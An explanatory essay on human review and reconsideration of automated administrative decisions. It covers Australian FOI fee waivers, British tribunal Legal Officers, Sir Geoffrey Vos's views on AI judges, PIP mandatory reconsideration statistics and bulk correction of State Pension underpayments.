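# Human Review and Reconsideration of Administrative Decisions Made by AI

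## How administrations divide decisions, and two kinds of error

An administrative decision is a public body's ruling on one person's case, such as whether they receive a benefit, a visa, a licence or a refund. Junior staff make most of these millions of decisions, and the law usually gives the person affected some right to have a more senior official, a tribunal or a judge review the result. Software now does part of the junior work. Some of it applies fixed rules that programmers have translated from a statute, and some uses machine learning to find patterns in past cases. Because the existing system already allows for mistakes by junior staff, it might also work for mistakes by software, at least where the stakes of each case are low. However, correcting one decision may not stop the program from making the same mistake in the next thousand.

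### One refused fee waiver

Suppose a woman asks an Australian government agency for documents under freedom of information (FOI) law. The agency tells her that she owes a charge for the work, and she replies that she cannot afford it. Under *FOI Guidelines Part 4 Charges* (2026), by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), she has 30 days to agree, dispute the charge or withdraw, and silence counts as withdrawal. If she disputes it, an officer must consider whether payment would cause her financial hardship and whether release of the documents would serve the public interest, and must answer within 30 days. The officer may find hardship and still insist on the charge, according to the Fitzroy Legal Service's *Commonwealth freedom of information outcomes of request and costs*. If the officer does insist, that is the first-tier decision, the initial decision on a case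 by a routine officer or, in other systems, by a machine.

Her next step is to ask for reconsideration, in which someone with power to change the first-tier decision looks at it again. She has 30 days to ask. Under the OAIC's *Part 9 internal agency review of decisions* (2024), the agency must pass the file to a different officer, senior to the first where possible. This officer has all the first officer's powers and may take new evidence, such as the bank statement she forgot to attach. The officer decides the whole matter afresh and owes the first decision no deference. If the agency doesn't answer within 30 days, it is treated as having confirmed the refusal.

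She can then appeal, which means taking her challenge to a body independent of the one that decided. Here that body is the Information Commissioner, whom she may also approach directly, within 60 days of the refusal. In a charge dispute that the law firm Sparke Helmore describes, the Commissioner weighed the applicant's hardship again and asked what the "correct and preferable decision" was. The phrase is characteristic of merits review, which the Administrative Review Council's *What decisions should be subject to merit review?* (1999) defines as a reconsideration of facts, law and policy by someone other than the first decision-maker. She can appeal the Commissioner's decision to a tribunal. This was the Administrative Appeals Tribunal until the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced it. According to *The allocation of merits review rights in Australia* (Townsend and Singh, 2024), the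 change left the model of merits review largely as it was.

Judicial review is narrower because a judge examines how the public body reached its decision, not whether the result was the best one. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review* explains that in England and Wales the body may make the same decision again, provided it does so lawfully. Australian law draws a similar line. A merits reviewer can make a fresh decision, but a judge can only order the original decision-maker to decide again (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021, *Designing for Contestation*). So if the officer never considered the woman's hardship, a judge could send the waiver decision back. If the officer considered it but gave it too little weight, she would have to show something close to irrationality, a ground on which British courts rarely intervene, according to the Institute for Government, a London think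 tank. Most people never reach judicial review. Justice Duncan Kerr, writing before Australia changed its tribunal, estimated that thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of people a year applied for judicial review there, compared with hundreds of thousands or perhaps millions for merits review.

A changed decision does not prove that the first one was wrong. The Merit Protection Commissioner's *Reviewing the merits of a case* notes that a reviewer with new evidence may change a decision that was correct when the officer made it. Officials and critics use the reversal rate, the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes, as a rough gauge of quality, but it can include decisions that were correct when they were made.

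### Why administrations split the work

The most obvious reason administrations divide decisions is volume. Thomas and Tomlinson (2017), in *Mapping current issues in administrative justice*, count around 12 million social security decisions a year at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, compared with roughly 300,000 reconsiderations and 150,000 tribunal appeals. They cite figures from 2015 showing that a reconsideration cost £79.59 and an appeal £592. At that price, tribunal hearings for all 12 million decisions would cost about £7 billion a year. Speed is another reason. The typical reconsideration for one sickness benefit took about nine days, while social security appeals in the spring of 2016 took an average of 17 weeks.

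Expertise is also scarce. First-tier officers have no legal background, and many of their decisions hardly require one. Thomas and Tomlinson distinguish rule-based decisions, such as whether a migrant has the specified sum in the bank, from evaluative ones, which require weighing conflicting evidence and giving reasons. Officers (and programs) can handle many of the first kind, leaving trained adjudicators for the second. Some mistakes are so simple that they don't justify a formal appeal. The Legal Aid Agency in England and Wales runs a "fixer" desk that lawyers can write to when staff have, for example, overlooked a document on file. The desk aims to reply within 24 hours, looks only at the original papers, and sends anyone with new information to an appeal.

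All this depends on somebody complaining. Of the 974,230 work capability assessments that the department completed between October 2013 and December 2015, just under 3% led to an appeal. Nobody knows how many of the other claimants would have won. Thomas and Tomlinson cite research that the choice to challenge a decision often has little to do with its quality. They suspect that parts of the system operate on an unspoken assumption that poor first decisions are tolerable because judges will fix them. They prefer to supplement challenges with audits of a sample of decisions, selected regardless of whether anyone complained. At the time, the department was checking a couple of decisions per officer per year.

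### Three places for a person

Suppose now that a program reads the fee-waiver applications. An officer can be involved in three ways. The agency may require an officer to approve each refusal before it goes out. It may give officers an override, a power to replace the program's result before or after it takes effect, which they use when they notice something questionable. Or it may let the result stand and offer reconsideration to applicants who ask.

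Of these arrangements, only approval covers every file. It also costs the most, so administrations pair it with triage, in which a rule or model sorts cases into those decided at once and those sent to a person. An override covers only the files in which an official notices a problem. Reconsideration depends on the applicant noticing one, and it comes after the refusal has begun to cause harm. However, the reviewer then has the applicant's account of what went wrong, which the approving officer lacked.

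Human approval can also be a mere formality, because people tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should lead them to reject it (automation bias). In *A New 'Machinery of Government'?* (2023), Paul Miller, writing as Ombudsman of New South Wales, says he would check whether officers have time to consider the output, can see the source material, understand what the output means, are senior enough, and are allowed to reject it, and whether they ever do. He adds that where an Australian statute gives an official a discretion, a person must actually exercise it, so discretionary decisions probably cannot be fully automated without express authority from Parliament. The waiver is such a decision, so on Miller's reading an agency could not safely leave refusals to a program and rely on later reconsideration for the human involvement.

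### What counts as low stakes

Proposals to let machines decide usually begin with low-stakes cases, but few define the term. Calls for a right to contest decisions with a "significant impact" have the same gap. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, found that many respondents to an Australian consultation on AI ethics wanted that phrase defined, and one asked whether the consumer, the service or somebody else would define it.

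A workable definition of a low-stakes decision is one where an error does the person little harm and the agency can fully undo it. That judgement depends on the size of the harm, whether it can be reversed and who bears the loss. The fee waiver seems to qualify, because the sums are often modest and the agency must refund the charge if a reviewer overturns it. A wrongly granted waiver costs the public a little, while the loss from a wrongly refused one falls on a person who has said she is short of money.

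Suppose an agency mistakenly stops a small housing supplement that covers the last part of a tenant's rent, then repays it in full eight weeks later. If the tenant has lost the flat in the meantime, the refund undoes very little of the harm. Size should therefore be measured against the person's means, and reversibility should cover the consequences of losing the money as well as the money itself. Courts already consider means when charging their own fees. The Federal Court of Australia's *Exemption From Paying Court Fees* requires the official deciding on hardship to consider income, living expenses, debts and assets each time a fee falls due. A program given only the amount in dispute cannot distinguish the tenant from someone who would barely notice the loss. Even the FOI charge is less reversible than it looks. An applicant with money can pay, keep her request moving and collect the refund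 later, but one without it may have to wait for documents she needs in imminent legal proceedings.

A second weakness of the definition is that a decision can be low-stakes while the rule behind it is not. If a program wrongly charges $40 to each of 25,000 holders of one kind of concession card, each decision is low-stakes, but together they take $1 million from people on low incomes. Few of those people have a reason to challenge the charge, since review can cost more than the claim. The High Court of Australia's *Information on reviewing the decision to refuse an application* (2026) lists a fee of $1,195 for asking the tribunal to review a refused hardship fee, or $100 for card holders and people in hardship. An agency therefore has to add up the losses by group before it automates such a rule.

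### Scattered mistakes and repeated ones

A case-specific error arises from the facts or handling of one file. A systematic error is one that a rule, model or data source repeats in every file of a certain kind. If a hundred officers each decide a hundred waiver applications and misread two, there will be 200 mistakes in 10,000 files. One officer may be tired, another may skip a page, and a third may confuse two applicants with the same surname. Some waivers will be wrongly granted and others wrongly refused, and the mistakes will not all fall on one kind of applicant. Reconsideration works well for these errors because a second officer is unlikely to repeat the first one's mistake. The errors are also somewhat visible, because two applicants in the same position get different answers.

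A single program deciding the same 10,000 files might misread the date on a particular card and treat the card as expired. If 200 applicants hold that card, the program also makes 200 mistakes, and its overall accuracy equals that of the officers. But unlike the officers' mistakes, which had separate causes and were spread out, the program's mistakes all have one cause, so every one is a refusal and all of them affect the same group. An applicant who tries again gets the same answer, and so does her neighbour with the same card, which makes the refusal look like policy.

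If these applicants challenged decisions at the 3% rate seen among the British benefit claimants, six of the 200 would ask for a review. Six reviewers might each correct one file without learning of the others. The remaining 194 applicants need bulk correction, in which the agency reopens every decision affected by a fault without waiting for each person to ask. Someone must recognise the fault first, which Miller expects to be hard. The people affected may each see nothing odd, and those who complain to an ombudsman usually complain about the outcome, often unaware that a program contributed to it.

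Both people and programs can make isolated and systematic errors. A program can get one file wrong because a clerk mistyped an income, and officers trained on the same bad guidance will all make the same mistake. Thomas and Tomlinson report a familiar criticism that British benefit reviewers habitually gave more weight to medical reports from the department's own contractors than to other medical evidence. A single program has one advantage over a hundred officers, because one repair can stop the fault everywhere. Miller warns that this repair may still be slow and costly when it means rewriting code that an outside supplier controls.

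### Review procedures designed for human error

Lyons and colleagues ask in two papers whether the ladder of review suits such faults. For *Conceptualising Contestability*, they analysed 65 of the public submissions on Australia's proposed AI Ethics Framework, from companies, universities, public bodies and individuals. Most of those that discussed procedure proposed the complaints, internal review, ombudsmen, tribunals and courts that already exist for human decisions. Few asked whether these would be fit for the purpose. Lyons and colleagues object that these procedures were designed to deal with human errors and biases. Their objection rests on argument rather than measurement, and they allow that the existing procedures may turn out to be the best available. They also suggest that respondents may simply have proposed what was familiar.

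They ask practical questions. A reviewer can check the data that went into an algorithmic decision, but should the reviewer also examine how the algorithm works, or ignore it and decide anew? If the reviewer decides anew, which rules apply, and may the reviewer rely on the information that the algorithm used? How would human reviewers keep up if a system that makes many decisions led to many challenges? *Designing for Contestation*, a workshop paper that draws on the lead author's experience in Australian government, goes through the features of administrative law one by one and raises more questions. Can a person contest the training data and the decision rules, or only her own result? Would review by another algorithm just return the same answer? If an input was wrong, can someone remake the decision without it?

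In the workshop paper, Lyons and colleagues argue that individual challenges may never reveal systematic error, such as a bias embedded in an algorithm. An audit by outsiders, who measure the system's performance against goals set in advance, may suit that task better. They compare this division of labour with the existing one in administrative law between tribunals, which correct individual cases, and an ombudsman, who can investigate a pattern. The longer paper adds the case of Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, in which challenges did expose the fault but the agency carried on. Tribunal members overturned individual debts on grounds that applied to many others, and the government conceded illegality only after a class action.

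## Tribunal staff in Britain whose decisions a judge will consider afresh

Britain's First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against government decisions, has a strong version of reconsideration. That makes it a better test of whether reconsideration could govern a machine than a weaker version would be. A government department makes the first decision on a benefit claim, and the claimant can then appeal to the tribunal. The tribunal's Social Entitlement Chamber covers social security, child support and criminal injuries compensation. Before a judge can hear one of these appeals, somebody has to settle smaller questions, such as whether to accept a late appeal or postpone a hearing. Trained staff who are not judges may now decide these questions. A party who dislikes the answer can ask a judge to decide the question afresh, and needs no grounds for asking.

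### From a pilot to a standing scheme

The staff's powers rest on rule 4 of *The Tribunal Procedure (First-tier Tribunal) (Social Entitlement Chamber) Rules 2008* (2008). The Senior President of Tribunals, the judge who leads the tribunals, can use this rule to authorise staff to carry out "functions of a judicial nature". The early authorisations were narrow. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Delegation of Functions to Staff in Relation to the Social Entitlement Chamber* (2014), staff could carry out only the functions the Senior President had specified, in the circumstances he had specified.

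In April 2016 Sir Ernest Ryder, then Senior President, replaced this with a general power. Staff titled "Tribunal Caseworker" could make any decision that a judge could make under the chamber's rules, except "substantive final decisions". The Rightsnet forum thread *Delegation of functions to tribunal caseworkers*, in which welfare advisers discussed the new statement, reproduces it in full. Ryder had approved the scheme for six months, extendable to twelve after a review. That October Ryder (2016) granted the extension in *Delegation of Functions to Tribunal Caseworkers First-tier Tribunal (Social Entitlement Chamber)* and promised another review at the end of it.

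The pilot became a standing scheme in July 2018. Ryder (2018), in *Practice Statement authorising Tribunal Caseworkers First-tier Tribunal (Social Entitlement Chamber)*, reported that he had evaluated the scheme's performance and was content to keep it, subject to periodic reviews led by the chamber's president. His statement contains no figures, such as how many decisions caseworkers had made, how many parties had asked for a judge, or how often the judge had reached a different answer. Even those figures would have been hard to interpret, because few requests for a judge could mean that caseworkers were deciding well or that parties hadn't understood the notice.

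A minor amendment of 21 July 2020 extended the power to court staff as well as tribunal staff, replaced the Senior President's "approval" with an authorisation under the Tribunals, Courts and Enforcement Act 2007, and removed a paragraph about how general an approval could be. *The Tribunal Procedure (Upper Tribunal) Rules 2008* (2008) originally contained a matching paragraph, under which an approval could cover specified functions, staff of a specified description and specified circumstances. The amendment did not change a party's right to have a judge consider a decision afresh, and the official text of the rule was still the 2020 version in March 2025.

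Lindblom's *Practice Statement from the Senior President of Tribunals*, issued in July 2022, uses caseworkers' new name, "Legal Officers", but keeps the same powers, exception and right to a judge. Legal Officers work alongside Registrars, who are legally qualified staff also supervised by a judge, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Delegation of Functions to Registrars First-Tier Tribunal (Social Entitlement Chamber)*. Both posts still existed when the judge in the Upper Tribunal's *SK v SSWP (PIP)* (2026) sent a disability benefit case back for a new hearing and noted that a Legal Officer, a Registrar or a judge might add further directions.

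### Who may decide, and what

The Senior President's statement alone does not empower any particular employee. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Chamber President's Guidance Note No. 2* (2025), which Judge Kate Markus first signed in September 2022, sets out the remaining steps. The Chamber President designates each Legal Officer in writing. A senior judge for the region, or the principal judge in criminal injuries cases, then nominates another judge as mentor. The Legal Officer receives training and starts to carry out a function while the mentor monitors and approves the work. When satisfied that the Legal Officer can carry out the function alone, the mentor recommends authorisation, and the senior judge decides whether to accept the recommendation.

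The authorisation covers named functions, which the senior judge records on a form and each regional office keeps on a list. So one Legal Officer might be able to postpone hearings but not yet to refuse late appeals. General supervision continues afterwards, but no judge has to approve each decision before it goes out.

The scope of the exception for "substantive final decisions" is unclear because neither Ryder nor Lindblom defined the phrase. One adviser on Rightsnet wondered what an insubstantive final decision would be. Another guessed that caseworkers could end a case by striking out an appeal that was late or outside the tribunal's jurisdiction, but could not decide whether someone was entitled to a benefit.

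The guess fits a later dispute about criminal injuries compensation, the Upper Tribunal's *R(KD) v First-tier Tribunal and CICA (JR)* (2019). A caseworker had refused to admit a late appeal, and a judge of the First-tier Tribunal had upheld the refusal. In the Upper Tribunal, Judge Wright examined what "considered afresh" meant and whether a caseworker's decision could in any sense be final. For the applicant, such a refusal has much the same effect as losing, because if it stands, no judge will decide whether they should have had the money.

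The exception therefore sorts decisions by type, but a procedural decision can still do serious harm. Anyone drafting a similar limit for a machine would need to check separately which procedural decisions can cause a person to lose their case. A list of permitted functions would also be safer than a general power with an exception, because it would give the machine no authority in situations the drafters had not foreseen. The tax chamber of the same tribunal used such a list for its human caseworkers. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Delegation of Functions to Tribunal Caseworkers First-tier Tribunal (Tax Chamber)* (2016) allowed them to carry out functions such as assigning an appeal to a category and giving directions about evidence.

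### The fourteen-day right

Under rule 4(3), a party has 14 days after the tribunal sends notice of a staff member's decision to apply in writing for "that decision to be considered afresh by a judge". The rule sets no other condition, so the party doesn't have to identify a mistake, produce new evidence or get permission. Challenging a judge's decision in the Upper Tribunal is much harder, because the party needs permission and has to show an error of law.

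Like the Australian officer who reconsiders a fee waiver, the judge owes the first decision no deference. The judge is also independent of the government department on the other side of the case, unlike a reviewer inside that department. But the judge is less independent of the Legal Officer, because they work in the same tribunal and the rule doesn't exclude a judge who supervised or trained that officer. The procedure is therefore a strong form of reconsideration rather than an appeal.

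The Upper Tribunal has protected the right to have a judge consider a caseworker's decision afresh even where a hearing had already taken place. In *T v Secretary of State for Work & Pensions (ESA)* (2019), Mr T was appealing against the refusal of a sickness benefit. On 1 February 2017 he emailed the tribunal hearing his appeal to say that he could not attend on 9 February and to ask for another date. A caseworker refused the next day, saying he had given no details of why he couldn't come, although he had cited family commitments. The notice gave him 14 days to ask for a judge to reconsider the refusal, but after seven days the tribunal went ahead without him and dismissed his appeal.

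Both sides agreed that the tribunal had gone wrong by overlooking the seven days Mr T had left. Judge Mitchell held that the tribunal had no power to waive Mr T's right at all, although the parties had assumed it could have done so if it had thought about it. Its power to excuse a party's failure to follow the rules did not allow it to take away a right that the rules gave the party. He also found a legal error in how the tribunal had dealt with the risks that work posed to Mr T's health, and he ordered a new hearing before a different panel.

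The caseworker's mistake concerned a single email and looked minor, but it led to a hearing in Mr T's absence and the loss of his appeal. Two years passed before the Upper Tribunal put that right. The right to ask within 14 days for a judge to consider a decision afresh is worth little if the tribunal acts on the decision before the 14 days are up. An agency that copies the British model for decisions made by a machine would have to delay the effects of a refusal until the deadline for asking has passed, or at least be able to undo them.

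### The German court officer

Germany also gives judicial work to a trained officer who is not a judge. The Rechtspfleger handles matters such as entries in the land register and the assessment of legal costs. Section 9 of the Rechtspflegergesetz, the statute that governs the post, makes this officer independent and bound only by the law, whereas a British Legal Officer works under a judge's supervision. Under section 11, a party can use any appeal against the decision that the ordinary rules of procedure allow. If they allow none, the party generally has two weeks to lodge an objection, called an *Erinnerung*. The Rechtspfleger may then correct the decision, and otherwise must pass the objection to a judge.

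In Germany, as in Britain, a disappointed party has about two weeks to ask for a judge's decision. The German objection goes through the original officer, who sees what the party thinks went wrong and can learn from it. Rule 4(3) doesn't require anyone to tell the British Legal Officer what the judge decided, although a supervising judge might well do so.

### A machine in the caseworker's place

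Much of the British scheme would still work if a tribunal gave postponement requests to a program. The Senior President could limit the program to a short list of functions. A senior judge could authorise it in writing for each function, and the region could add it to its list. The party could still ask for a judge, who would read the email and decide afresh whether to move the hearing. In Mr T's case, a human judge would probably have seen the words "family commitments", whether a member of staff or a program had missed them first.

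The training is harder to reproduce for a program. A mentor watches a new Legal Officer handle a series of requests and infers that the officer will handle later ones sensibly. This works fairly well for people, because someone who understands 50 requests will probably understand an ordinary 51st. A program can pass the same trial and then fail on wording that no trainee would find difficult. But a tribunal could test a program on thousands of old requests, far more than any mentor could watch, and could deliberately include awkward ones. Such a test might give better evidence than mentoring does, though only about the version tested. If the supplier changed the program, the written authorisation would have to lapse until somebody had tested it again.

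Replacing a Legal Officer with a program would also change who is responsible for a decision. A mentor can ask an officer to explain a refusal, and a senior judge can presumably withdraw the officer's authority if the answers are bad enough. The officer has a job and a reputation to protect, and so has a reason to read the email properly that a program lacks. A judge could still withdraw a program's authority, but could not explain to it what it had overlooked. Responsibility would pass to the people who chose, authorised and maintain the program, and the scheme would need to name them.

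The biggest difference is in the pattern of errors, as with the program that misread the date on a card. A program that failed to recognise family commitments as a reason would refuse every parent and carer who used those words, and those who didn't ask for a judge would miss their hearings. Correcting the errors in bulk would be laborious here, because the tribunal would have to set aside the decisions and hear the appeals again.

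Supervision of human officers offers some chance of noticing a repeated mistake, although nobody designed it for that purpose. Judges in the same region train the Legal Officers, supervise them and hear the applications for a fresh decision. If one officer kept misreading emails, a judge might hear about it and speak to the officer. This is an inference from how the tribunal arranges the work, and no figures show how often it happens. A program used in several regions would have no such judge supervising it in any of them. Rule 4(3) does not require the tribunal to log each fresh decision, with the reason for the change and the version of the program, or to have one person read the log, but the tribunal would have to do both to connect the refusals that different judges had corrected.

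The *T* case shows another way one challenge can affect other cases. The Upper Tribunal's rulings on points of law bind the First-tier Tribunal, so Judge Mitchell's decision should have stopped other panels from holding hearings too early. A judge's fresh decision on a postponement sets no such precedent. But Judge Mitchell's directions concerned only Mr T, and did not require anyone to look for other claimants whose hearings had gone ahead within the 14 days.

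### Vos and the argument from consent

Sir Geoffrey Vos, who leads the civil courts of England and Wales as Master of the Rolls, has argued in a series of speeches that machines will take over some of the decision-making. His usual example is the assessment of personal injury damages, which judges base on awards in earlier cases. Vos (2025), in *What a difference a year makes*, estimated that an AI could do this in a couple of minutes, while the parties might wait two years for a judge. By April 2026, Vos (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, was predicting programs that could decide many routine cases as reliably as human judges.

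He nevertheless thinks that a court should not impose a machine's decision on anyone who hasn't agreed to it. In the 2025 speech he gave three reasons for caution. A judicial decision is a last resort, so after any appeal there is usually nobody left to correct it. A machine may never adequately reproduce human emotion, empathy and insight. Its answers come from the state of knowledge at one moment, so law made this way might stop developing with human thought, especially if people became unable to check it. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles everyone to an "independent and impartial tribunal", and he also asked whether a machine could ever be one. He said that some lawyers think it could, but many more think not.

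Vos (2026), in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, a lecture in Sydney in August, sided with the doubters but qualified his view with "probably". He added that, whatever the answer on article 6, the right to a human judicial decision is so well established that only legislation could change it. In April he had said that human judges would surely still be needed for the final appellate decisions about people's basic rights. In Sydney he left open, for the coming debate, whether every case should keep a final appeal to a human judge.

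Vos separates judicial decisions from administrative ones. In the April speech he allowed that a government might use AI to decide the amount of someone's pension, because the person could still challenge the result before a judge. His argument therefore requires a human judge further up, but not the claimant's consent to a machine's first-tier decision. The Legal Officer's work falls between the two categories, since it is judicial in nature but open to a fresh decision by a judge. If a machine did that work, a party who let the 14 days pass would hardly have given the "fully informed consent" that Vos wants, at least unless the notice stated that a program had made the decision and what kinds of mistake it was known to make. A tribunal might still argue that the party had accepted the machine's answer.

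Consent is also weaker protection than it appears. Vos expects litigants to agree because the machine will be quicker and cheaper, and he expects their acceptance to "rapidly become automatic". Two companies that choose an AI arbitrator for a construction dispute can protect their own interests, but a claimant who has no income and faces a long wait for a judge may agree to almost anything that gets a quick decision. Even freely given consent does little to protect people from systematic error. A person can sensibly accept a program because it is right 98% of the time without knowing that it is nearly always wrong about people in her situation.

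Vos does not think that putting a judge in charge of the machine solves the problem either. In Sydney he said the hardest part of the subject was the line between a decision that a machine makes and one that it only assists. An AI can produce advice far faster than a judge can check it. Vos warned that a judge who receives 1,000 decisions is bound to end up approving what the machine recommends, because of the pressure to save time and money. This is a prediction, though experiments on automation bias are relevant to it. Even at five minutes each, which is little time to read a file, 1,000 decisions would take a judge about 83 hours.

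Under rule 4(3), the judge considers only the cases in which a party asks for a fresh decision. If 3% of the parties asked, which is the appeal rate among the British benefit claimants described earlier, the judge would see 30 of the 1,000 files and could spend nearly three hours on each. The judge would also have a party explaining what was wrong. The extra time and the explanation make a real second decision much more likely, though only in those 30 cases.

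Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, is more wary of AI in the law than Vos is. Vos told his Sydney audience that, in a lecture earlier in 2026, Bell had called his own approach "relatively conservative". Vos said Bell's concerns include poor training data, biased algorithms, algorithms that fail, chatbots that confidently give an answer and then abandon it when challenged, and users who don't understand how the systems work. He suspected that he and Bell agreed on more than they disputed. Vos generally replies to such objections that human judges are also biased and make mistakes, and that it would be illogical to hold AI to a different standard.

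That reply is persuasive about how many mistakes to tolerate, but poor data and embedded bias cause systematic errors, which can go unnoticed even when a program is as accurate overall as the caseworkers. A tribunal could hold both to the same standard of accuracy and still need to sample the program's unchallenged decisions, a check it doesn't apply to its staff.

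## Reconsideration and bulk correction of British benefit decisions

Many appeals to the Social Entitlement Chamber start with a decision by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which has separate procedures for single and repeated mistakes. A claimant who disputes a decision must ask the department to reconsider it before appealing to the tribunal. If the department learns that it has underpaid a class of people, it can search its records for them and pay them without waiting for each to complain.

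### Asking the department to look again

The compulsory request is called mandatory reconsideration. The easiest example to follow is Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a benefit that helps with the extra costs of long-term illness or disability. A health professional assesses most claimants, and a DWP case manager then decides whether to make an award and at what rate. If a program alone made these decisions, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 would also give claimants a right to human intervention.

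Under the *Decisions and Appeals Regulations* (2013) for PIP and several other benefits, a claimant normally has one month to ask for reconsideration, and up to a year longer with a good reason for the delay. A different officer in the department then reads the file, along with anything the claimant has added, such as a consultant's letter. This officer can award a benefit that the first one refused or raise the rate, but can also lower or end an award.

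The reviewer has a narrower duty than a judge who considers a caseworker's decision afresh. Under section 9 of the Social Security Act 1998, the department need not consider any issue that the claimant has not raised.

The department has no fixed deadline for answering reconsideration requests. According to official statistics in DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), the median reconsideration of a new claim took 43 days in April 2026, down from 79 days a quarter earlier. A ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) shows that by October 71,000 PIP reconsiderations were waiting, along with 88,500 for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. At the spring rate of 91,000 a quarter, the department would need about ten weeks to clear the PIP queue.

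The evidence a reviewer has strongly affects the outcome. In 2019 the department began contacting claimants, where appropriate, to collect more evidence before it reconsidered. The share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23% in January to 39% in December. Reviewers would probably have changed some of the refusals they confirmed under the old method if someone had phoned the claimants.

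### From 3.6 million decisions to the tribunal

DWP also tracks groups of PIP decisions through each later stage. The table covers decisions made after an assessment between January 2021 and December 2025, with reconsiderations and appeals up to March 2026. Initial decisions are those on new claims and on transfers from an older disability benefit. Award reviews re-examine the entitlement of people who already receive PIP.

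| Stage | Initial decisions | Award reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions after an assessment | 3.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Requests for reconsideration | 710,000 (20%) | 300,000 (12%) |
| Completed reconsiderations that changed the award | 16% | 28% |
| Completed reconsiderations that led to an appeal | 34% | 37% |
| Appeals that DWP conceded before the hearing | 19% | 45% |
| Hearings that the claimant won | 65% | 80% |
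| All decisions overturned at a hearing | 3% | 1% |

Based on the percentages for initial decisions, reconsideration changed about 114,000 awards, the department conceded about 47,000 appeals, and tribunals overturned about 108,000 decisions. Together these make up 7 to 8% of the 3.6 million, though this counts some people twice because they won a little at reconsideration and more on appeal. The total will rise as the department and the tribunal clear the remaining cases.

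### Why 65% is not the error rate

Claimants win 65% of hearings, but that figure does not measure how often the department gets PIP decisions wrong, because very few decisions reach a hearing and those that do are not a random sample. Somebody who received the full award has no reason to appeal. Among people who were refused, those who persist probably more often have strong evidence, a good adviser or the energy for a long dispute. Decisions that were too generous hardly ever reach a tribunal, since no claimant would complain about them.

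Claimants' 65% success rate at hearings is consistent with very different error rates in the department's decisions. If the 108,000 cases the department lost were 65% of the hearings, tribunals heard about 166,000 cases and agreed with the department in 58,000. The following calculations assume, for simplicity, that tribunals are always right. If the department decided 10% of the 3.6 million cases wrongly, 30% of the 360,000 wrong decisions reached a hearing, compared with about 2% of the correct ones. If it decided 40% wrongly, 7.5% of the 1.44 million wrong decisions reached a hearing, compared with about 3% of the correct ones.

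Tribunals are sometimes wrong, and they often have evidence that the case manager lacked, including the claimant's own account in person. Award reviews give another reason not to read too much into the overturn rate, since claimants win 80% of those hearings but tribunals overturn only 1% of all review decisions.

Reversal rates are more useful when an agency tracks them over time and by type of decision. In July 2021 the share of PIP reconsiderations that changed an award jumped. DWP attributes this mainly to people who had not returned their claim form. The department had changed the time allowed for returning it and automatically refused claimants who missed the deadline. This rule led to many refusals that reviewers later reversed, a pattern that was visible in the monthly figures but would not have been in a single file. However, the figures covered only people who had asked for reconsideration,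 and reversing their refusals did not help anyone who had missed the same deadline and given up.

### Settled early or worn out

The department defends compulsory reconsideration as a way to settle disputes early. On the 2015 figures, a reconsideration also cost less than a seventh as much as an appeal. A claimant whose only problem is a missing letter is better off with an answer in six weeks than with a tribunal hearing many months later.

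Critics reply that the reconsideration step wears claimants out. Both sides can cite the same figures. Of every 100 completed reconsiderations of initial PIP decisions, 16 changed the award and 34 led to an appeal, so at least 50 claimants got no change and went no further. Some may have accepted the reviewer's explanation, while others may have been too ill or discouraged to appeal. The statistics do not separate the two groups. To find out, the department would have to have someone independent decide a random sample of these cases. A sample of 1,000 would give the share of wrong decisions to within about three percentage points.

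The department's concessions on appeal support the critics. It conceded 19% of appeals against initial decisions and 45% of those against award reviews, always after a reviewer had already looked at the case. New evidence will explain some of these changes. But if the department concedes nearly half of the appeals in one category before a judge hears them, many claimants are having to appeal to get the second look that reconsideration is meant to provide.

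Critics also say that reviewers once had a target for upholding decisions. In 2017, in reply to a freedom of information request, the department disclosed a performance measure that called for reviewers to uphold 80% of original decisions. It apparently dropped the measure later. Managers may have meant it as a check on the quality of first decisions, because good decisions should survive review, but as a target for reviewers it was perverse. In December 2019, reviewers changed 39% of awards after asking claimants for more evidence, so they would have missed the target by 19 points. A fixed target is even worse for detecting systematic errors, because a sudden rise in reversals is one of the few signs of such errors that reconsideration produces.

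Because claimants must go through reconsideration before they can appeal, the department also controls access to the tribunal. In *AP v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2025), a claimant disputed how the department had treated his housing costs in Universal Credit. The department declined to issue the notice that normally completes a reconsideration because it said his case involved a "policy issue". Without the notice, the First-tier Tribunal struck out his appeal. The Upper Tribunal allowed his challenge, holding that the department's conduct could only mean it had considered whether to revise the decision. The policy issue was a poor reason to keep the dispute from a judge, since such disputes are likely to affect other claimants too.

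A government-commissioned review of PIP, led by the social security minister Sir Stephen Timms and two co-chairs, reported in November 2026. According to FE News' *Timms Review Deep Dive* (2026), it recommended that DWP systematically feed lessons from reconsiderations and appeals back to the people who make first decisions. This would give DWP a way to use individual corrections to address common causes of error. DWP's *Timms Review recommends overhaul of disability benefits system* (2026) said the government had immediately accepted two recommendations, a fast track for people with severe conditions and fewer unnecessary award reviews. The government was still considering the rest, including the feedback proposal.

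### The search for underpaid pensioners

The department corrects repeated errors in bulk through a procedure called Legal Entitlements and Administrative Practices (LEAP), which can start only after somebody has noticed the error.

One LEAP exercise concerned the State Pension. Married women can qualify for a higher pension based on their husbands' National Insurance contributions, widows can inherit some entitlement, and people over 80 can qualify for a minimum amount. DWP's *State Pension underpayments* (2025) explains that the department should have made certain increases automatically, and that it learned in 2020 that some people had not received them. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into underpayments of State Pension* (2021) found that the increases often depended on caseworkers setting reminders on the computer system, for example for the date when a husband reached pension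 age, and that caseworkers often failed to set or act on them.

A pensioner was unlikely to notice the underpayment herself, because her payments arrived regularly and she would have had to know the rules and her husband's contribution record to see that they were too low. In early 2020, more women began contacting the department to check their pensions after media coverage of women who had lost large sums. The department confirmed in August that there was a significant problem. Complaints had exposed individual errors before, but the National Audit Office found that the department had no way to review such cases for a common cause.

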